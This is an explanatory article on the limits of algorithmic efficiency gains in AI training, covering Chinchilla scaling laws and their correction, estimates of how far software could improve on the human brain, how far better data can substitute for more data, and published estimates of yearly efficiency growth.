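# Limits to algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training, and how far better data can replace more data

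## Training efficiency, data quality and what a ceiling would mean

Training efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to train an AI model to a given level of ability. By most published estimates, the computation required for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has fallen several-fold each year. Part of the gain comes from better training methods and part from better training text. *AI software progress*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, counts both as software progress to distinguish them from gains due to more and better hardware.

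Better hardware and better software both lower training costs, and their effects are easy to confuse. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a program to classify images from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips, and only the rest came from gains in training efficiency.

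It is unclear how long the software gains can continue. They may reach a hard limit or become too expensive to find. It is also unclear how far a small, well-chosen body of text can replace a large one.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, a computer runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

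After the original training run comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, so that a text predictor learns to follow instructions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques of this kind and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. That figure is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5 in 2025.

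Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, in FLOPs (one FLOP is one operation). For pretraining there is a handy rule:

C = 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and that takes about twice as many again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two never differed by more than about 10%.

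The rule also means that the same budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

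DeepMind tested this on a large run. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The team also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly altered the mix of text, so the new balance of parameters and data may not explain the whole gain.

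The 400 smaller runs fitted a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The term A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite model, and it shrinks as the number of parameters grows. B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. E, the irreducible loss, remains even when both terms vanish, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer would choose.

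In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from the colors in one of the 2022 charts, refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants.

| Constant | Role | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | scale of the model-size penalty | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
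| B | scale of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them and so stopped too early. Rounding made the error worse, because reducing one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13% at typical data sizes. The 2022 constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained with 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the two other methods in the 2022 paper. The corrected constants are still imprecise (the standard error on B is about 1,300), so any arithmetic with them is illustrative.

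The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ from a standard calculation by as much as 15.2%. They reran the analysis with three versions of the counts and got a ratio near 20 each time. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because this lets them train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The best ratio may also depend on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula, with lower prediction errors in most of its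 tests.

Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. On this measure, more compute or a better method could remove at most the remaining 0.16. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00. That difference of less than 0.03 in predicted loss accompanied a gap of nearly eight points on MMLU, so even small differences in loss can matter.

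### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers need a common unit to compare improvements as different as a new optimizer and a cleaner data set. Davidson, Denain and their colleagues used training compute. If a model trained with an improvement uses compute C, and the method without it would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The team devised the measure for techniques applied after pretraining, but it also works for pretraining.

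Suppose a developer with Chinchilla's budget, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, reaches a loss of 1.97. If a new method reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute, about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. The developer can then save compute or use the whole budget with the new method. Using the whole budget should match what the old method would have achieved with four times as much compute, about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOPs. That larger figure is the effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.97 to 1.94.

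That last step assumes that a method worth a factor of 4 on the small run is worth a factor of 4 on the big one, which is often false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, so it can differ between laboratory scale and the scale of the largest models. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Measuring only the small models would have understated the gain at PaLM's size by more than half. A gain could equally shrink with size, and small experiments would then overstate it.

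The choice of test matters as much as the choice of scale. Davidson and colleagues looked at the compute-equivalent gain from the further training on human examples and preferences that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The gain exceeded 3,900 for following instructions and 130 on some other language tests, but on many others it was 1, meaning no improvement. A compute-equivalent gain is close to meaningless unless the test is named, especially for improvements aimed at one kind of task.

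### Gains from the model and gains from the data

Model-side gains come from using a better architecture, optimizer or training procedure on the same data. Data-side gains come from training the same model, with the same procedure, on better text, which developers get by removing junk and duplicates or by mixing more mathematics and code into the web pages. In practice, developers change all of these at once between one model and the next, so outsiders can rarely tell which change caused the improvement.

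Irreducible loss, the term E in the Chinchilla formula, does not measure data quality. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the formula to several data sets and gets values of E from about 1.4 for Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and stories, to 2.4 for RedPajama, which is mostly web text. The low value means that Cosmopedia is easier to predict. It does not show whether a model trained on Cosmopedia knows more than one trained on RedPajama. To find that out, an experimenter has to test both models on the same questions.

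Compute efficiency and data efficiency can also move in opposite directions. A model is more data-efficient if it needs less distinct text to reach a given performance, regardless of compute. By the corrected formula, a run on the Chinchilla recipe could match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, but it would need about three times as much text. That tradeoff is worthwhile when text is plentiful, but may be impossible when text is scarce. With 1.4 trillion tokens, each read once, the formula allows no loss below about 1.89, because a larger model doesn't reduce the data penalty. When text is scarce, a method that let models learn more from each token would be valuable even if it saved no compute.

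### Three things people call a ceiling

The irreducible loss is the most literal candidate for a ceiling, although it is a floor under prediction error. Under the corrected constants, halving the remaining distance to it takes nearly 50 times the compute. But the floor does not limit training efficiency, because a better method could still reach any loss above it with less compute. Scores on tests of ability have a limit too. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly changes the score, and a flat score is little evidence about the method behind it.

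The effective limit, by contrast, is the point beyond which no better software could raise ability on the same hardware. Such a limit must exist, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of distinct programs, and one of them is the best, but this argument does not show where the limit lies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put it many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond current methods, on admittedly rough assumptions. They treat better chip designs and greater chip production as separate sources of effective compute, each with its own limit.

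Progress could also slow for economic reasons, with each improvement taking more researchers and more experiments than the last until developers decide that the money is better spent elsewhere. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that this could happen long before progress reaches any physical limit. A slowdown would therefore be poor evidence that the effective limit is close, and showing that the limit is distant does little to rule out a slowdown. Much of the disagreement about ceilings comes from people using evidence about one kind of ceiling to settle questions about another.

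### What is held fixed

A method that makes existing abilities cheaper to train does not necessarily make new abilities possible. Pilz and colleagues call the lower cost an access effect, because more developers can afford a given performance. They call the new abilities a performance effect, because each developer gets more from the same budget. In the worked example above, the same factor of 4 produced both effects. This happens when an improvement acts like an increase in compute, which not all improvements do.

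Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is the clearest exception. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This is an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but the student did not surpass the teacher. Ho argues that a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOPs can distill that model into cheaper ones, but can't use distillation to get a more capable model from another 10^25 FLOPs.

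Training compute is also hard to account for, because published figures usually cover only the student. Adding the teacher's training compute to DistilBERT's brings the total to about 103% of BERT's, which eliminates the saving. Leaving out most of the teacher's compute is reasonable if the teacher already exists and serves many students, but if somebody has to train it first, the omission makes software progress look faster than it was. The same problem arises when one model is trained on text generated by another, and developers now use a good deal of such text.

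Forecasters care about these distinctions because hardware growth may slow if developers run short of money, electricity or chips. Further progress would then have to come mostly from software. If the effective limit is far off and improvements stay affordable, AI could advance a long way on existing hardware. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement it measured to two changes whose benefits grow with compute, and Ho infers that rapid software progress may be hard to sustain without larger training runs. In that case, slower hardware growth would slow software progress too.

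## Theoretical estimates of where the limit lies

Physics sets a fairly definite limit on the energy efficiency of computer chips. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues use that minimum in their March 2025 note on physical limits to calculate that conventional chips could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than today's. Software has no comparable constant, and nobody has derived how little computation it takes to learn what a human expert knows. Published estimates of the effective limit therefore start from the human brain, which can learn this much, and guess how far a designer could improve on it.

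The most detailed attempt is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper simulates how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same, and the distance to the effective limit is one of its inputs. (In the simulation, the returns to research effort also fall steadily to zero as software nears the limit.)

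### The gap between AI training and human learning

The first half of the estimate compares the computation a human brain does in becoming an expert with the computation used to train an AI system. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so learning to be an adult expert takes about 10^24 FLOPs. For the AI system they assume a training run of 10^28 FLOPs, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest developer could manage by the end of the decade. The AI system therefore uses 10,000 times as much computation as the human, a difference of 4 OOMs.

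The comparison is valid only if the person and the AI system end up equally capable. Forethought assumes that they do equally useful research per FLOP. This fits its definition of the system, which replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 900,000 human equivalents, and with 10^21 FLOPs per second it could run a million at the brain's rate. The assumptions are consistent with each other, but they are not evidence that 10^28 FLOPs would be the right amount of training. Forethought calls its estimate a "very toy calculation" and widens the range for the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs.

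### Seven ways to improve on the brain

In the second half, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much better the best possible learning could be than human learning. They list seven sources of improvement and give a range for each.

| Source of improvement | Reasoning | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A lifetime is too short to fill a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
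| Irrelevant data | Experts spend few of their hours studying their own field | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Poor data | Good teachers present material far better than most experience does | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only local information | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Human variation | Combining the best genetic variants could raise intelligence well above the present range | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
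| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly and has to fit its design into a genome | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People share knowledge through slow, imprecise language | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplying the low ends gives 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, which is just under 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted more than once, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding this range of 4 to 10 OOMs to the earlier 2 to 6 gives their total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they estimate that this total equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

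The three data factors account for about half of the OOMs at the low end and 8.5 of the 14 at the high end, but the largest of the three is about the quantity of data. Only the factors for irrelevant and poor data concern choosing or writing better material, and together they contribute between 1 and 3.5 OOMs. On Forethought's figures, better data could therefore be equivalent to about 10 to 3,000 times as much compute, and most of the possible improvement comes from other factors.

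The March note estimated about 12 OOMs, compared with the August midpoint of 11, because it started from a different system. Davidson and colleagues considered GPT-6, then hypothetical, and assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. That gave a training run of 10^29 FLOPs and a gap to the brain of 5 OOMs. They added the same 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 15, and took the midpoint. The two estimates are close but not independent, because both rely on the same seven guesses.

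Progress may also level off before it reaches the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests treating it as equally likely to level off at any doubling before the limit. On that assumption, a limit 12 orders of magnitude away would mean an average gain of about 6 orders of magnitude.

### Greater ability and cheaper training

Forethought applies its range to ability at a fixed amount of training compute, not to the compute needed to train a system of fixed ability. Cutting a run of 10^28 FLOPs by 16 OOMs would leave 10^12, which is enough for a model of Chinchilla's size to predict about seven tokens. That is too little to train an AI with the ability of an expert researcher, however good the software.

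Equivalently, the estimate means that the best possible software on 10^28 FLOPs would match the software of that time on between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOPs. This is hard to rule out, but also hard to test because nobody will ever run the comparison.

Davidson and Houlden themselves cite past efficiency gains as a reason for doubt. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. But those studies hold ability fixed and measure the fall in the compute needed to reach it, which must hit a hard floor sooner. They provide little evidence about how much more ability a developer could eventually get from the same compute.

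### How much the brain proves

The argument's main strength is that it rests on a system that already exists, the brain. If brains use 10^24 FLOPs to learn what an AI system needs 10^28 FLOPs to learn, then current methods can't be close to the best possible. How convincing this is depends on how much computation the brain actually does.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The methods included estimating the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from artificial systems that already imitate part of it. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. Over 10^9 seconds, the plausible range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOPs of lifetime learning. A system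 trained with 10^28 FLOPs would then be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, the same range as Forethought's.

Carlsmith estimated a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOPs per second, though he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. At that rate, a human lifetime of learning would take 10^30 FLOPs. Forethought's hypothetical AI system would then already learn more efficiently than a person, so the brain would no longer prove that greater efficiency is possible.

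Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, that doesn't prove that AI developers can match its efficiency on their chips. Carlsmith's figures assume ample memory, fast communication, and software that "may be very hard to create". A brain stores long-term memories in the same place as it computes, while most computers have to move data back and forth. Forethought adds that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't do. An algorithm that suits neurons could waste most of a chip's capacity.

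Another objection is that a newborn's brain is not an untrained model. *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a LessWrong post, treats evolution as the brain's training. If hundreds of millions of years of selection count as training, lifetime learning is only the last stage, and its 10^24 FLOPs are a misleadingly small part of the total compute. A reply to the post instead compares model training with learning during a lifetime, and multiplies Carlsmith's figure by a billion seconds, as Davidson and Houlden do.

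The size of the genome supports the reply. Forethought estimates that the genome holds at most about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes). Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about a thousand times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a fully trained network. It could have passed on an excellent learning rule and some useful instincts, but those would count as good software, which a developer would have to find only once. Evolution's long search is therefore weak evidence against a distant limit, and better evidence that reaching it would take a lot of resources.

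### The undertrained brain

The largest of the seven factors comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to the brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 10^14 synapses, which they count as parameters, and receives one data point per second, or 10^9 over thirty years. That is one data point for every 100,000 parameters. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper that a training run with the Chinchilla ratio could reach the same loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

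The corrected Chinchilla constants give nearly the same answer. With 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.89, and almost all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A run that balanced parameters and data would reach the same loss with about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 50,000 times less than the 6 × 10^23 estimated for the brain with the 6ND rule.

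That balanced run would produce a language model with about 300 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens with less than a hundredth of GPT-2's training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes GPT-2's output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. Human experts clearly do better than that, so the formula can't describe the brain with these inputs. Either the brain learns vastly more from each data point than a language model does, or the estimate of one data point per second is far too low.

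Brains might still benefit from much more experience. Forethought acknowledges that the brain's best balance could be completely different from Chinchilla's, which is why its range for the factor runs from 10 to 100,000. But Chinchilla's formula doesn't describe the brain, so it can't be used to locate the answer within that range. This uncertainty matters because the factor accounts for more than a third of the 14 OOMs.

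Language models already get plenty of data for their size. The factor describes the gain from applying the brain's way of learning to the amount of text a machine can train on. Developers have the text but not the learning method, so gathering more text would not produce this gain.

### Words heard and tokens read

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is some 10,000 times as much language as a child hears by early adolescence.

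The gap in total computation is much smaller. At 10^15 FLOPs per second, a brain has done about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs by the age of thirteen, and Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10^23. Per word, however, the child has used about 7,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla.

Comparing a child with Chinchilla is unfair in several ways. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, and children also see, touch and ask questions, which must help them learn what words mean. Chinchilla's training text also covers far more subjects than any child has heard of. Still, the comparison shows that the brain can be strong evidence for better data efficiency but much weaker evidence for better compute efficiency, because a learner that does a lot of computation on each sentence may need few sentences but still a lot of compute.

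### Overlapping factors and narrow ranges

The seven factors overlap, so some gains could be counted twice. A good textbook is both more relevant and better organized than ordinary experience, so it could count under two headings. Freeing a learning rule from the brain's local updates could count as removing a physical constraint or as inventing a better rule. Davidson and Houlden cut the high end of their range by a factor of 10,000 to allow for this, but they did not adjust the low end, which overlap would also inflate.

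Multiplying all the high ends also assumes that every factor turns out as large as possible. If the factors are instead independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range of OOMs, the total averages 9 OOMs and has a more than 80% chance of falling between 7 and 11. That range is narrower and higher than Forethought's 4 to 10. But the factors are probably not independent, since the same few people guessed them all and could have erred in the same direction each time.

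Readers of the paper complained that the range was too narrow. They asked why the gain from better learning rules should stop at a factor of 30, rather than 300 or 3 million, if physics doesn't limit it. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain and had other people review the guesses. He said the factor for learning rules was a catch-all for whatever the list had missed, and accepted that he had probably understated the uncertainty. He also reran the simulation with a high end of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. The chance of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%.

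Davidson defended the exercise by arguing that several of the factors rest on things a reader can check, such as the hours an expert spends studying. That seems right, but the factors a reader can check are mostly the small ones. The paper now states that physical constraints and better learning rules could each contribute more than its upper figures. The estimate is good evidence that current software is more than about an order of magnitude from the limit, if Carlsmith's central range is about right. It is very weak evidence for any particular number beyond that.

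### Irreducible loss as a floor

Learning theory gives a more exact limit, the irreducible loss E in the Chinchilla formula. With the corrected constants, a balanced run of 10^28 FLOPs would reach a loss of about 1.845, less than 0.03 above E. Six further orders of magnitude of effective compute would bring the loss within about 0.002 of E, and sixteen would bring it within 0.00004.

After the first few orders of magnitude, even small reductions in loss can make a model much more capable, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematical problem, for example, one token might decide whether the answer is right. Raising the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90% would turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, but would lower the average loss over the solution by only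 0.0022.

Irreducible loss also limits only how accurately a model can predict text that people have already written, not how useful the model can be. A developer can later reward the model for correct proofs or working programs, which doesn't require it to imitate any writer. The unpredictability of human wording then does not limit how good the proofs or programs can be.

A tiny remaining loss does not refute the Forethought estimate, but the scaling law doesn't support it either. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much ability as it has in recent years, and nobody has measured whether that holds so close to the loss floor.

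### What better data can do in the formula

The same formula shows how far better data could substitute for more data. If careful selection made each token as useful as ten ordinary ones, D would become 10D in the data penalty B/D^b. Because the corrected exponent b is about 0.366, the penalty would shrink by a factor of only 2.3.

The table applies this to Chinchilla. The last column shows how many times as much compute a balanced run on ordinary data would need to reach the same loss.

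| Worth of each token | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 1.931 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 1.913 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.905 | 26 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.899 | 39 |

The data penalty measures only the harm from training on a finite sample, so it can't fall below zero. Perfect data would eliminate it but leave the model-size penalty at 0.081. For a model of this size, even perfect data would therefore be worth less than a fortyfold increase in compute.

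A developer can get around this by making the model larger. If each token is worth ten ordinary tokens, the best use of Chinchilla's compute budget is a model about 3.3 times as large, trained on a little under a third as many tokens. The predicted loss then falls to 1.92, and the improvement is worth the full factor of ten. The 300-fold gain from better data at the top of Forethought's range would similarly need a much larger model, since at Chinchilla's size the gain would be only about 21-fold.

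These estimates treat data quality as a multiplier on quantity, which is convenient but may not be true. Different data could also change the scaling law's exponent, which would matter more in the long run.

### Where the scaling exponents come from

The exponents determine how quickly returns to additional resources diminish. With the corrected values, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If both exponents were twice as large, it would remove more than half. An improvement that changes only A or B saves the same proportion of parameters or tokens at every scale, while one that raises an exponent becomes more valuable as training runs grow.

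Several theories hold that the exponents come mainly from the data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) treat training examples as points on a surface with d dimensions, and the model as filling the gaps between them. The same number of points leaves wider gaps in more dimensions. If the model fills the gaps with straight-line approximations to a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the spacing and the loss with the fourth power. With D examples, the spacing shrinks as D^(-1/d), so the exponent is about 4/d. Ten times the data cuts the avoidable loss by a factor of about 2.5 when d is 10, but only about 1.26 when d is 40.

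The team also changed the data to test whether the exponent would change. Merging an image collection's categories into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, but adding noise to the images had a strong effect. The theory predicts this if the structure of the inputs matters more than the classification task, though the result may not hold for text, which is very different from photographs.

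In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues instead explain scaling by supposing that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, each of which it either has or lacks, and that a few are useful constantly but most only rarely. If the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^-(1+α), and a model's parameters have room for the n most common skills, the loss from the missing ones shrinks as n^-α, so the exponent for model size is α. A skill must also appear often enough in the training text for the model to learn it, which gives a smaller exponent for data, α/(1+α). In a test on artificial puzzles of varying frequency, small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

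The corrected Chinchilla constants don't fit the simplest version of this theory well. From a model-size exponent of 0.348, the theory predicts a data exponent of about 0.26, but the corrected fit gives 0.366. The faulty 2022 fit was much closer to the theory, which predicted 0.25 where the fit gave 0.28. All these constants are imprecise, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to give little weight to exponents that happen to agree.

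If data alone fixed the exponents, model-side gains would be limited to reducing A or B. A better architecture could store each skill in fewer parameters or learn it from fewer examples, but it could not make the curve steeper. Each invention would then be worth the same factor on a small run and a large one, so small experiments would be a good guide to the largest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is evidence against this strict view, since it measured improvements whose value grew with compute. That finding could be reconciled with the view if a good architecture can exploit regularities that a worse one misses, so that the data effectively has fewer dimensions for it.

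Neither theory predicts a point where the loss stops falling, because a power law approaches its floor without reaching it. They do suggest a use for data curation. In the account by Michaud and colleagues, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as much ordinary text to learn. A developer can find or write examples of that skill instead of relying on chance, and can change how steeply the loss falls by making rare skills appear more or less often.

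## Estimates of efficiency growth from released models

A limit on training efficiency would eventually make yearly gains smaller. Most estimates of the gains so far come from comparing released models, because outsiders can look up a model's test scores and often estimate its training compute, but can't afford to repeat the training run with older methods. Researchers estimate a growth rate from this data in two ways.

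The simpler way is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute used to reach it. If that minimum fell from 10^24 FLOPs to 10^23 in a year, training efficiency rose tenfold. Few models perform exactly alike, so researchers accept any model within a narrow band of performance and draw a line through those that set new lows in compute. The line may rest on only two or three models. In an extreme case from Ho's essay for Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

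This method measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute developers need to match a result somebody has already achieved. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress can therefore be much faster than the leading developers' own gains from a given amount of compute.

The other way is to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from compute and release date. Any improvement beyond what the growth in compute predicts counts as software progress. This method uses all the AI models, not just the record-setters, but if the equation is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and adding more AI models won't fix it.

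### From threefold to twentyfold a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the best-known estimate, is a statistical analysis of how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and assumes that better methods made each parameter and each token worth a constant percentage more every year. Of about 90 versions of the equation, the preferred one implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

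The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining, and its data end before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the team never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models.

Extending the series to newer models requires a measure of ability that works for both weak and strong ones. No single test is enough, because old models fail nearly every question on a hard test and new models correctly answer nearly every question on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It places model ability and test difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best predict the scores. A model whose ability equals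 a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

To separate software from compute, the team used a second equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier of ability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

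That figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve Llama models. The first two Llama families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, a difference the team could not explain. Across the three families, the uncertainty range runs from no gain to 50 times a year. As a check, the team tracked the least compute used to reach each of ten overlapping levels of ability. The yearly gains ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10.

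*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, the time horizon devised by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The horizon of leading models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2019. With unchanged methods, that growth would have required compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Compute actually grew roughly fourfold a year, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 a year is attributed to better software.

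Estimates are higher when they measure how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Ho's essay lists a 2025 analysis by Scher, which tracked the least compute used to reach each of several fixed performance levels. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold per year, though one level gave 30,000-fold. Scher judged the overall gain to be 20-fold per year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
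|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, pretraining only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 (across three families) |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute at fixed ability | 10 | 2 to 400 (across ability levels) |
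| Scher | Judgment based on catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho's essay | Judgment, counting post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The ranges are not directly comparable, since some describe statistical error, some the spread between cases, and some an author's degree of belief. The narrowest is probably too narrow. Ho's essay reports that recalculating with updated data widened the first interval to between 1.5 and 64.

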